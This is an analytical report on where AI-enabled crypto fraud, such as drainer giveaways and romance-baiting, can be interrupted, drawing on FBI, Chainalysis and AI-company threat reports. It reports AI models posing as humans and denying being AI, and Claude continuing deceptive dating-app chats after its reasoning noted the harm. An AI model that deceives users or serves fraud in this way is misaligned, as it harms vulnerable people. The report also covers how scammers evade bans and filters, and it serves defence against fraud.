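# Where to break AI-enabled fraud chains, from model output to wallet drain

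## How the fraud chain runs, from first message to cash-out

AI-enabled fraud is deception for money in which criminals use artificial intelligence for part of the work, such as writing and translating messages, inventing a face or a voice, or building a website. One criminal rarely does the whole job. In the fraud chain, criminals use a model to produce the lure, send it through a social network or phone company, direct the victim to a website, and move the money through a wallet or an exchange. Launderers then turn the proceeds into something the thieves can spend. Most of these steps depend on a legitimate business that could refuse to take part.

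Much of the money moves as cryptocurrency. People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) for 2025, and $11.4 billion of that was connected in some way to cryptocurrency, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together and no bank controls. A private key is a long secret number, and whoever has it can move the funds at the matching address on the ledger. A wallet is the software or device that stores the key and uses it to sign transactions, which authorises them. Most wallets can also write the key out as a list of ordinary words, called the seed phrase, and a thief needs only those words to take the funds.

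A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that moves assets by fixed rules when someone calls it, and a token is a unit of value that such a program tracks. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar, and the company that issues it can often freeze it. An exchange is a business where customers trade ordinary money for crypto and back. The large exchanges hold their customers' keys and check their identities. Anyone can see on the ledger that one address paid another, but not who controls either address. Nobody can cancel a payment once the network has confirmed it.

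### Two frauds

The first example is a fake token giveaway. New crypto projects sometimes give free tokens to early users (the industry calls this an airdrop), so a fake offer can seem plausible. The thief imitates an airdrop, brings the victim to a website and gets the victim to sign a request that gives the assets away, a technique called signature phishing. The software behind it is a drainer, which the Security Alliance, a group of crypto security researchers, describes as malicious code that a phishing site loads to trick visitors into giving up control of their assets. Few thieves write their own drainers. The operators of a drainer service maintain the software and supply it to affiliates, who find the victims. On average, operators keep about 20% of the takings and affiliates about 80%.

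In the other example, a stranger builds an online friendship with the victim over weeks, then proposes an investment that does not exist. This is called romance-baiting. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, also lists the names "pig butchering" and "cryptocurrency confidence schemes". It is a type of payment scam, in which the victim sends the money but is deceived about the reason for the payment.

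Both frauds pass through the same five stages: generation, distribution, landing page, taking the money and cash-out. Different people may run each stage. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, described how criminals divided the work around one phishing kit, Lighthouse, in a chapter that Asia Times republished. Developers supplied software and website templates, data brokers sold lists of targets, spammers sent the texts, a theft group turned the stolen information into money, and administrators ran the forums where the others met.

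### Generation

A giveaway scam needs a web page and a short announcement that both sound like a known project. A romance scam needs a plausible person with photographs, a job and a habit of writing every morning, perhaps in a language the scammer speaks badly. Later, it also needs a convincing trading site. A language model can write the text for both scams, and face-swapping or voice-cloning tools can help with the rest.

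Criminals can also buy much of this ready-made. Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of threat intelligence at Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee that Chinese-language criminal markets sell social media profiles, lists of names and phone numbers, mass-texting tools, AI for deepfakes and fake investment platforms, all for cryptocurrency (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). The scams still rely on human workers alongside AI. The FBI attributes most crypto investment scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour, so the person typing the affectionate messages may be a captive.

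The company that runs the AI model could intervene at this point, before the victim has lost anything. It can see the requests, the replies, the account behind them and any pattern across accounts, but not the victim. A warm message to a stranger also reads much the same whether a lonely person or a criminal sends it. If the criminal runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no company can see any of this activity.

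### Distribution

In September 2025, one giveaway campaign targeted victims through an unusual channel, GitHub, the site where programmers keep and discuss code. The Security Alliance traced 30,181 fake notices to a single attacker, who posted them between 20 and 25 September using 38 accounts and some automated applications. Most of the notices impersonated Gitcoin, a programme that funds open-source software. After 22 September, GitHub's security team deleted most new notices within minutes.

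Affiliates also buy search adverts, sometimes through accounts hijacked from genuine advertisers. Check Point Research's *Inferno Drainer Reloaded* documents another path, from a legitimate crypto website to a fake Collab.Land bot and then to a phishing site. Online communities use the real Collab.Land bot to check what tokens their members hold.

A romance scam begins with a text message, a social media contact, an advert or a match on a dating app. According to the FBI, the scammer then quickly moves the conversation to a messaging platform. If the two met on a dating app, the app could have compared the scammer's profile with thousands of others, but it can no longer see the conversation by the time serious talk of money begins. The messaging service may use encryption that prevents it from reading the conversation, but it still has account details and users' complaints.

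Social networks, advertising companies, phone carriers and messaging services can all act at this stage, before the victim has lost any money. They are best at spotting bulk activity, such as 38 accounts posting 30,000 notices, so one account that writes attentively to a handful of people does not stand out.

### Landing page

A lure has to send its readers somewhere, and the GitHub attacker used twenty web domains for this. When GitHub removed a batch of notices, the websites stayed up, and the attacker often reused their domains in new batches.

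A giveaway page invites the visitor to connect a wallet. Connecting reveals the wallet's address and, because the ledger is public, what the wallet holds. It does not move any assets by itself, so a visitor who closes the page at this point loses nothing.

In a romance scam, the landing page is a fake trading platform. In the chapter from Asia Times, Chainalysis recounts a US forfeiture case involving one such site, Tickmilleas. Its domain was registered in November 2025 through a registrar in Singapore. The site imitated a real financial services firm and took bitcoin, ether and two dollar stablecoins, mainly from victims in the United States. The network behind it operated from Tai Chang, a scam compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border.

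Unlike a giveaway page, a fake trading platform keeps the victim coming back. According to the FBI, the platform shows invented profits, and the scammers offer loans to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear. For weeks, therefore, the victim alternates between visiting the site and sending money. Taking the site down partway through may prevent later deposits and alert the victim, but the earlier deposits are already gone.

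The businesses that could intervene are the registrar that sold the domain name, the site's host, browser makers, and wallet makers whose software checks a blocklist. They can see the domain's age, its resemblance to a known brand, the page's content and any complaints received, but generally not the conversation that led the victim there. Without that conversation, a fake brokerage can look like a small real one.

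### Taking the money

Here the two frauds part.

The giveaway site asks the connected wallet for a signature, supposedly to claim the free tokens. The victim signs. Depending on the request, this either transfers the assets at once or gives the thief a token approval, which is permission to move them later. The wallet maker is the last party that can step in, and it is unusually well placed to do so because its software holds the request before the victim signs. It can check the addresses against a blocklist or use transaction simulation, which runs the request in advance to show what would leave the wallet. It may have only seconds to do this. Once the ledger records the transfer, nobody can reverse it, but an owner who notices an unused approval can still revoke it.

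The romance scam contains no such request. The victim opens an account at a genuine exchange, pays in from a bank, buys crypto and sends it to an address the scammer supplied. Even a wallet that displayed this transaction perfectly would show only what the victim intends, which is to send this amount to that address. The scammer has lied about who owns the address and what will happen to the money. Even a perfect warning about signatures therefore cannot stop most payment scams. A warning about the destination might, if somebody has already linked the address to a scam. Chainalysis reports that many romance-baiting operations now also use impersonation and wallet-focused tricks, so the two types of fraud sometimes overlap.

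The romance scam has a longer run-up that is visible to the victim's bank. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026) summarises FinCEN's analysis of reports from financial institutions. Victims often drain their checking and savings accounts, then sell investments and retirement holdings, then borrow against the house, on credit cards or through personal loans. Banks and other deposit-takers reported about $6.4 billion in suspected scam-related activity, and they often saw these steps as they happened.

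PYMNTS points out that a bank may see a customer financing the fraud before it can prove that the final payment is fraudulent. A customer who cashes in a pension to buy crypto may be a fraud victim or an ordinary investor. Burns Koven told the Senate that banks may hesitate to limit what customers do with their own money, and that both banks and crypto firms need guidance on when to intervene. She wants them to check where a payment is going at the time of the transaction, instead of relying on odd behaviour alone. Her employer sells the data for that check, but the argument doesn't depend on her word, because the destination address is the only part of the transaction that distinguishes a scam from a bad investment.

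Some victims, especially older ones, instead deposit cash into a crypto ATM on the scammer's instructions. The ATM's owner is then best placed to interrupt the fraud, and Burns Koven favours state rules requiring owners to set transaction limits, give receipts and refund some payments.

A victim who moves money from their bank to their own exchange account still controls it, so the loss is avoidable until the crypto leaves that account. Some of the best evidence on late intervention comes from Operation Level Up, in which the FBI identifies people caught up in a crypto investment scam and contacts them. In 2025 it notified 3,780 people, and 78% of them did not know that they were victims, so the warning told them something new. The FBI stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings and stopped a woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. It estimates that it saved people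 $225.9 million that year, or about $60,000 each, but this figure is less certain than the 78% because nobody can observe how much they would otherwise have sent.

### Cash-out

Stolen crypto sits on a public ledger, and the thief has to turn it into money that can't be traced back to the theft. In the Tickmilleas case, victims paid through US exchanges, and the funds then moved rapidly through several wallets into a few consolidation addresses. Burns Koven testified that in recent years scam proceeds have gone from such addresses mainly to centralised exchanges, which hold customers' funds. Scammers also increasingly use decentralised exchanges, smart contracts that swap one token for another, and Chinese-language money laundering networks. Most of this laundering runs through firms outside the United States. A drainer affiliate has the same task, but it is more awkward because the stolen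 funds are in whatever tokens the victims held.

An exchange that receives the money can freeze the account, and it may know the account holder's identity. A stablecoin issuer can freeze its own token at any address, but bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do this. Tracing companies and the police can follow the money between wallets but need an exchange or issuer to stop it. The transfer can't be reversed at this stage, though the money can still be recovered with difficulty. A freeze holds it where it is, and returning it to the victim usually takes a legal process. Burns Koven argues that traceable and often freezable assets should put fraudsters at "a fundamental disadvantage", but recovery so far has been slower than that suggests. In November 2025 London's Metropolitan Police secured convictions in a case that recovered more than 61,000 bitcoin from an investment fraud that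 ran in China from 2014 to 2017.

In 2025 the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asked banks to freeze $1.16 billion across 3,900 incidents, and $679 million, or 58%, was frozen. Most such incidents have historically been business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment. The recent growth has come from tech support fraud and hijacked accounts. Only 64 of the 642 incidents with victims aged 60 or over were investment or crypto cases. The 58% rate covers bank transfers that were reported quickly, so it is a poor guide to what crypto victims can expect.

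For many victims, the fraud continues after cash-out. The FBI also received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, in which criminals pose as officials, lawyers or tracing firms and offer to get the lost money back. Complainants reported losses of $1.4 billion, some of which may be from the original fraud.

### How much money each fraud takes

Scam wallets received at least $14 billion in 2025, according to Chainalysis. Drainers took $83.85 million that year, down steeply from 2024, according to Scam Sniffer, a firm that tracks wallet phishing. The first total is about 167 times the second, but the two firms measured different things, and the US government's figures differ from both.

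| Count | Amount | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Asia Times | At least $14 billion, 2025 | Worldwide payments into crypto wallets that the firm has linked to scams | Wallets it has not yet linked; payments that never became crypto |
| Scam Sniffer | $83.85 million from 106,106 victims, 2025 | Drainer thefts through phishing websites on Ethereum-type blockchains | Other blockchains, direct hacks, stolen keys, thefts it could not track |
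| FBI, all crypto complaints | $11.37 billion in 181,565 complaints, 2025 | Any complaint that refers to virtual currency, extortion and ransomware among them | Victims who did not complain |
| FBI, crypto investment fraud | $7.28 billion in 61,559 complaints, 2025 | The investment complaints within the row above | Victims who did not complain; crypto scams under other headings, such as romance or tech support |
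| FinCEN, in PYMNTS | About $12.7 billion in 33,904 reports, September 2023 to December 2025 | Suspected crypto investment scams that financial institutions reported | Scams that no institution noticed; the sum is suspected activity, not confirmed loss |

Chainalysis also projects a total of $17 billion for 2025. The firm keeps linking wallets to scams after a year ends, and its annual totals have grown by an average of 24% from one report to the next, which would raise $14 billion to a little over $17 billion. For 2024, it first reported $9.9 billion and projected $12.4 billion, close to the $12 billion it now counts. But a heading in Burns Koven's testimony, "$17B stolen in 2025", presents this projection as a count. Both the $14 billion and $17 billion figures also measure what scam wallets received, which can overstate net losses because high-yield investment schemes pay early investors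 out of later deposits.

The drainer figure is a lower bound because Scam Sniffer does not count losses on the Solana or Tron blockchains. Inferno, the drainer that the Security Alliance found most active, also works on both, and a rival called Rublevka concentrates on Solana. Scam Sniffer's total also omits the year's largest theft by deceptive signing. In February 2025, attackers took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit by falsifying the screen for approving transfers. They did not use a phishing website, so the theft falls outside Scam Sniffer's definition. Including it would bring losses from deceptive signing to about $1.5 billion, still only about a ninth of what Chainalysis counted for scams.

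Average losses per victim differ as sharply as the totals. Drainer victims in Scam Sniffer's count lost $790 on average, while the average crypto investment complaint to the FBI was about $118,000. People with large losses are more likely to complain than people who lose a few hundred dollars, so the true gap must be narrower, but it would have to shrink a great deal before the losses were comparable. The FBI estimates that fewer than 4,000 conversations in Operation Level Up saved more than two and a half times as much in 2025 as the total drainer losses Scam Sniffer counted.

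Full-year counts for 2026 are not yet available, and the US figures published so far this year all stop at December 2025. The largest is a Consumer Federation of America estimate, relayed in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), that Americans lost $80.7 billion to crypto-related crime in 2025, against $11.4 billion in reported losses. That ratio of about seven to one matches the federation's ratio for all online crime, so the estimate seems to rest on a general rate of under-reporting rather than on evidence about crypto victims. It is also hard to reconcile with blockchain data. If all that money moved as crypto to scammers, Chainalysis has missed more than four fifths of it, even before counting victims outside the US. Under-reporting is certainly real, but $80.7 billion is a weak basis for choosing where to act.

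The totals show how much money is at stake at each stage, but not where extra effort would prevent the most loss. Halving the drainer thefts that Scam Sniffer counted would save about $42 million a year, and so would stopping 0.3% of the payments that Chainalysis counted. Which is easier depends on how much of the fraud a measure can catch, what it costs, and how much of the fraud returns when criminals switch to another tool, channel or recruit. An AI company can act before any victim has lost money, but it sees almost nothing of the victim. An exchange sees the money itself, though often after the victim has sent it.

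## The case for stopping fraud at the AI model

Criminals in many separate fraud operations use the same few AI services. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level scammers and many of them trafficked. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate, and draft replies to a victim's latest messages.

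AI companies argue for stopping fraud at the model because scammers' activity is concentrated there. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can close a network of accounts that serves several kinds of fraud, whereas a bank sees the same gang's activity one customer at a time. An AI company may also see a fake adviser's biography or a draft advert before anyone has received it. It can refuse the work, ban the account and tell a social network what to look for. These steps don't require persuading the victim, who may trust the scammer more than the bank by the time of payment.

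### How AI companies intervene

Developers build some protection into the model by training it to decline harmful requests, so a user who asks outright for a fake bank alert should get a refusal. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a case in which Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. That user was building spyware and phishing pages rather than running a scam, and the safeguards were less consistent when the requests looked harmless. Most of a romance scammer's requests also look harmless, since the usual one is to translate a friendly message.

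A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories, such as ordinary conversation or fraud. Anthropic runs classifiers on users' requests and on Claude's replies, before or after delivery. If a classifier flags fraud, Anthropic can stop the reply or send the account to an investigator. Google also uses classifiers with its Gemini models, builds protections into the models, and closes accounts.

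Investigators can compare conversations across an account, and accounts across a network. Anthropic's team looks for patterns of misuse with software that summarises large volumes of conversation. Scams are easier to recognise at this level because one affectionate message proves nothing, while an account used to court several people under several names is harder to explain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) even describes scam workers who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Once OpenAI finds an operation, it bans every account it can link to it.

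It can also share what it has learned, such as web domains and the names of fake apps, with platforms, other AI companies and the police. Platforms send tips to AI companies too, and two of OpenAI's published scam investigations began with a tip from Meta or its subsidiary WhatsApp.

### A scam network in Poipet

The WhatsApp tip led to the network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026). The ChatGPT accounts very likely originated in Cambodia, and their users probably worked in or around Poipet, a border city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The users ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time and often combined them. For instance, a worker posing as a girlfriend would build trust and then introduce an investment in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling site staff offering bonuses,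 or as police officers demanding a fine for a serious crime.

Workers used ChatGPT to help with almost every part of this. They invented dating profiles and investment experts, translated conversations on WhatsApp and Telegram, wrote promotional posts, and generated images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a crypto trading screen. In their messages, they promised guaranteed returns, asked the target to keep the conversation secret and set false deadlines. When a target was ready to pay, they asked for a deposit or an activation fee, then for a screenshot of the transfer.

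The network also used ChatGPT for office work. Staff used it to make adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas, and to keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but the material is consistent with public reporting on forced labour in the region's compounds. A bank or a social network would probably not see any of this, so an AI company may hold evidence for a trafficking case as well as a fraud case.

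OpenAI banned the accounts, gave indicators to industry partners and the authorities, and tried to make it harder for the same people to return. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom will have paid nothing, and that individual victims lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify these losses and does not know the total. Nobody can say how much money the ban saved, because the earlier losses are unknown and the scammers have not been seen since. WhatsApp had also noticed something before OpenAI began to investigate, which weakens the claim that AI companies see fraud first.

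### What the other cases add

OpenAI's cases from 2025 suggest that it often sees a scam only after the scammer has contacted the victim. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group, apparently working from Cambodia, that wrote comments under strangers' social media posts, often about golf, and typically chose men over 40. More often, the group used ChatGPT to translate conversations already under way, between Chinese and Japanese or English. OpenAI could therefore read the later steps of the scam, including the push to transfer money, when there may still be time to prevent a payment.

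Many of these approaches failed without any intervention. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some of the public comments got no response. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), the case that began with Meta's tip, describes scammers who advertised well-paid work writing fake reviews, then demanded an "activation fee" before victims could withdraw their supposed earnings. The scammers sometimes asked targets why they had stopped writing, and OpenAI judged that few targets paid. Counting banned accounts, or even targets, is therefore a poor way to measure the money saved.

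OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a case that is stronger evidence for acting at the model. Scammers who probably worked from Cambodia sent bulk text messages to US phone numbers, and one reached an OpenAI investigator. The texts led to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen people seemed to be discussing investments, some more confidently than others. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block, so OpenAI could see that what looked like several independent investors to a group member was all one script.

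After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages blaming a competitor for false reports. OpenAI says large scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection.

By February 2026 OpenAI had found a partly automated scam, which it named "Date Bait". The scammers bought adverts for an invented dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what he was looking for and sent him on to Telegram. There, human workers used ChatGPT to press him into paying for a series of "tasks". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and a "kill" value, the final sum they hoped to extract. OpenAI thought the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, though it could not verify the scammers'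 claims. With such a report, police could warn victims while the fraud is still under way, as the FBI does in Operation Level Up.

OpenAI's own assessment of Date Bait gives less support to acting at the model. It judged that targeted adverts were a key driver of engagement in that scam, and that AI-generated content did not appear to be decisive in the operations it had studied. Another network ran a recovery scam by posing as lawyers and as the FBI's complaint centre. OpenAI's models produced a fake New York bar membership card for it, which should have been among the easiest requests to refuse.

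The largest operation in this group, reported by Anthropic, was a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that period, an average of no more than 94 per person. Users paid in coins to keep matching and messaging, so the studio earned money from the conversations and did not need to propose a fake investment. It hired real people for video calls and social media follows, and mixed in about one of their profiles for every three AI personas. Anthropic (2025) had already reported a much smaller operation the previous August, a romance-scam bot that one criminal ran as a service for others.

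Google's recent threat reporting has a different emphasis. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announces the company's November report, concerns autonomous cyberattacks. Google covers fake token giveaways and crypto investment fraud in *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, where the remedies are rejecting adverts and suspending advertisers. Google owns both a leading AI model and a very large advertising business, and it describes acting against these scams through the advertising business.

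### Helping people check a message

The public can use the same models for protection. People ask ChatGPT to help them identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, according to OpenAI's October 2025 report. OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT for this up to three times more often than for scams. For every scam operation in the report, OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone and suggest sensible precautions.

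The ratio of three to one is the top of OpenAI's estimate, and OpenAI can count only the criminal use that it recognises. A single criminal use may also do far more harm than a single check prevents, for example if it produces a text that goes to thousands of phones. The greater limit is that a person has to be suspicious enough to ask, and most of the people whom the FBI contacted in Operation Level Up did not know that they were victims. Checking is therefore more likely to help with an odd text from a stranger than with crypto advice from someone the victim has considered a friend for two months.

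### Why friendly messages pass the filters

Gressel and colleagues tested whether automatic filters could detect romance-baiting. For ethical reasons they could not send real conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 250 conversations based on a scammers' playbook. Each spanned seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and covered only first contact and trust-building. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations for accuracy. The researchers also generated tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats, and ran everything through three filters that companies offer to developers. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

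| Conversations flagged, out of 250 of each kind | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting conversations and found that every flag was a mistake, so they set the true detection rate at 0.0% for all three filters. One flag classed a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI's filter flagged romance-baiting far more often than ordinary chat, but it may not have been detecting the scam. The romance-baiting conversations ran for 210 to 350 turns over a week, which left many chances for a false alarm, and the ordinary chats may have been shorter.

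Llama Guard's results are the most informative because it was the only one of the three filters that caught any scams. It did well on tax scams, which use urgent threats, and on e-commerce scams, in which a supposed buyer claims to have overpaid and asks for the difference back. It had nothing to match in the romance-baiting conversations, where every message was friendly and nobody had yet asked for money. The other two filters mainly look for abusive language and missed every type of scam. This shows that filters built to find abuse don't work against fraud, which is a narrower finding than the headline figure suggests.

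The evidence of fraud has to come from the sequence of messages and the account's other activity, so making the filters more sensitive would not solve the problem. Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce 4,000 false alarms per million ordinary chats. Gressel and colleagues recommend software that looks for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money.

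They also warn that the AI company may never see the scammers ask for money, because senior staff take over from the low-level workers at that point. But in several of OpenAI's cases, the scammers also used ChatGPT to write or translate their demands for payment. OpenAI banned those accounts after investigating them. The filter test did not cover such investigations, so its 0.0% is not the detection rate for AI companies' defences as a whole.

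Even when a model has the relevant information, it may still comply. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona and asked in five ways whether they were AI, 20 times each. The models did not admit it in any of the 300 answers. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but Anthropic found much the same in the dating apps in April 2026. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges the company sampled. In a few, it identified the harm in its reasoning but still did not refuse, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

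### Models that criminals run themselves

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, so it cannot check users' requests or ban their accounts. Of the safeguards described above, only the training to refuse is included in the downloaded model.

*GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Doddipatla, 2026) measured how well that training holds. The researchers ran eight open-weight models offline, gave each one 800 phishing prompts (200 each for web pages, emails, text messages and phone scripts), and counted how often it produced something a criminal could use unchanged. The most resistant model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, did so for 2.5% of the web prompts and 33.5% of the text-message prompts. The most compliant did so for 84% of the web prompts and 98.5% of the phone prompts. Models of similar size can therefore behave very differently, although the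 researchers suspect that Llama's low rates reflect general caution more than specific safety training.

*GuardPhish* also reports that models can recognise phishing requests and still fulfil them. Five of the eight models had earlier sorted all 70,015 prompts into phishing and legitimate, and the best of them agreed with the final labels about 97% of the time. Those labels came largely from the five models' own majority vote, which inflates their scores. The abstract compares a similar recognition figure, 96%, with the 98.5% for compliance, but the model that reached 98.5% was not among the five. There is still a clear gap within one of the five models, which missed about 1% of the phishing prompts when sorting but then wrote usable phone scripts for 75% of the phone prompts in the test.

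Mishra and colleagues trained small add-on filters to catch phishing prompts before they reach the model, and the best was 98.27% accurate on their data. A company that runs an open-weight model for its staff or customers could install one, but a criminal who runs the model has no reason to, so the filters do little to answer the objection.

Most criminals still seem to use commercial services. According to the trade publication Security Affairs, summarising an earlier Google report, most threat actors cannot build their own models and rely on established services such as Gemini. The seller of Xanthorox presented it as a private AI for malware and phishing, but it ran on commercial and open-source tools. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed all used ChatGPT and had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

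This answer may not hold for long. Downloading a model is much easier than building one, and a scammer who mostly needs translation does not need the best model. The gangs may prefer ChatGPT largely because it is convenient. If bans make it inconvenient enough, some gangs will probably move to models whose use no company can observe. The interviews ended in 2025, so we can't tell from them whether this has begun. While the gangs stay, however, their accounts provide evidence about their staff, methods and victims, even when a ban does little to disrupt them.

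### Operations that use several providers

The dating-app studio gave each AI provider a different job. Claude wrote the personas' conversations. A small model from another company suggested replies for the hired workers, scored faces for attractiveness and checked photos, while an image-editing model made the profile pictures. Anthropic reports that neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any single exchange. A provider that handled only the profile pictures would have seen even less evidence of either.

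A refusal by one provider also may not stop the work. OpenAI describes a political example from China, in which ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. A scammer who needs a translation has more alternatives than that user did.

Attackers can also get around bans by replacing their accounts. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, the May 2026 report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes attackers who pool accounts from several AI companies and automate the supply of new ones, so that losing any one account matters less. The dating-app studio got its access through resellers and rotated it. In another Anthropic case, which involved biological research rather than fraud, a banned operator returned within days.

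AI companies reply that they can combine what each of them sees. Anthropic told the other providers what their models had been doing for the studio, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps' publishers and how the apps had passed store review. Google adds that AI companies can look for network traces of account-pooling services, which would let them act against many accounts at once. Both measures make it harder to hide an operation by splitting it up, but one company has to recognise the fraud before it can share anything. The next step may then depend on a business outside the AI industry, such as an app store. If Apple and Google remove the dating apps, the studio can no longer reach users through their stores, whichever model writes the messages.

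## The case for stopping it at advertisements, messages and accounts

A scammer who has finished a lure still has to get it to people, and a few companies own most of the channels. In Singapore, scammers first reached the victim through an online platform in 89% of cases in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all owned by Meta, accounted for 34% of all cases. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, with the largest share on Facebook, according to the Federal Trade Commission figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026).

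At this stage it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT, a downloaded model or a person wrote the lure. An advert also has a buyer, whom the platform can try to identify through their account and means of payment. OpenAI's investigators judged that targeted adverts were a key driver of the Date Bait scam, which gives some support to intervening at this stage.

### How the controls work

A customer needs only a user account to buy most adverts on Meta's platforms, and opening one takes an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta does not check those details, a fraudster it bans can sign up again. Advertiser verification means requiring proof of identity before accepting an advert. Google began introducing this for all advertisers in 2020 and had verified more than 90% of them by 2025, according to a Reuters investigation republished by the insurance trade publication Carrier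 Management (2025).

Verification shows the platform who is paying, but an identified advertiser can still lie, and a criminal can use someone else's identity. After Singapore tightened its rules for registering SIM cards, scammers kept obtaining local cards through shell companies and people who registered cards for them. For financial adverts, Singapore's newest rules therefore require platforms to check both the advertiser's identity and that it holds a licence from the financial regulator or another local authority.

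Platforms also use software to score adverts and accounts by how likely the advertiser is to be a fraudster. Each platform decides how high the score must be before it blocks the advert, charges more for it or bans the account.

Users' reports can expose accounts that the software misses, if somebody acts on them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. The estimate is in internal documents obtained by Reuters, whose articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. One article describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose hijacked Facebook account began promoting a crypto investment. She estimated that she and her friends reported it more than 100 times. Before Meta took the account offline, a former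 colleague had lost C$40,000 and at least four other military colleagues had lost money. An identity check would not have helped, because the account belonged to a real person whom the victims trusted.

A bank or other business can send texts that display its name instead of a phone number, and scammers can copy that name. With a registry of sender names, phone companies can block or label texts whose senders have not registered the name they display. The registry does not stop scammers who text from ordinary numbers.

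An app can also warn users when a stranger contacts them, without judging what the stranger has written. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asks platforms for real-time alerts on private messages, friend requests and suspicious links in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*. Such alerts suit romance-baiting, in which the first messages contain nothing that a filter would catch. But the alert may come weeks before the request for money, and by then the user sees the stranger as a friend.

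The evidence for early warnings is thin. Singapore's official app, ScamShield, alerts more than 100,000 Android users a month to at least one scam call or message, but that figure doesn't measure how many would otherwise have paid. There is more evidence for later warnings. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police and banks texted more than 9,180 people who appeared to be in the middle of a scam, and the police estimate that this averted S$99.5 million in losses. That estimate, about S$10,800 per person, has the same weakness as the FBI's for Operation Level Up.

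### Text messages in Singapore

Singapore's registry of sender names for text messages offers some of the best before-and-after evidence at this stage. The registry opened in March 2022 as a voluntary scheme, and phone companies blocked texts that misused a registered name. Scams by text fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) by IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator. That drop probably overstates the registry's effect, because IMDA had brought the launch forward in response to a surge in text scams (IMDA, 2022), and some of the surge might have passed anyway. Texts' share of all scam reports fell much less, from 10% in 2021 to about 8%.

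Registration became compulsory on 31 January 2023, and texts from unregistered names have since carried the label "Likely-SCAM". Cases fell by 70% in the next three months, according to a later summary by IMDA. The summary gives no case counts, but other figures suggest that the fall lasted. Ten per cent of Singapore's scam cases in 2021 would be about 2,400, whereas texts accounted for 450 of 37,308 cases in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The fall can't all be credited to the registry, because phone companies also began scanning texts for scams in 2022.

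Fraud as a whole grew while text scams shrank. Singapore's scam cases rose 47% in 2023, and those that began on social media rose from 7,539 to 13,725, according to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive. Some scammers may have switched from texts to social media. But at 8% of cases, text scams would have numbered about 2,500 in 2022. Even if every one had moved, they would explain only about two fifths of the rise on social media.

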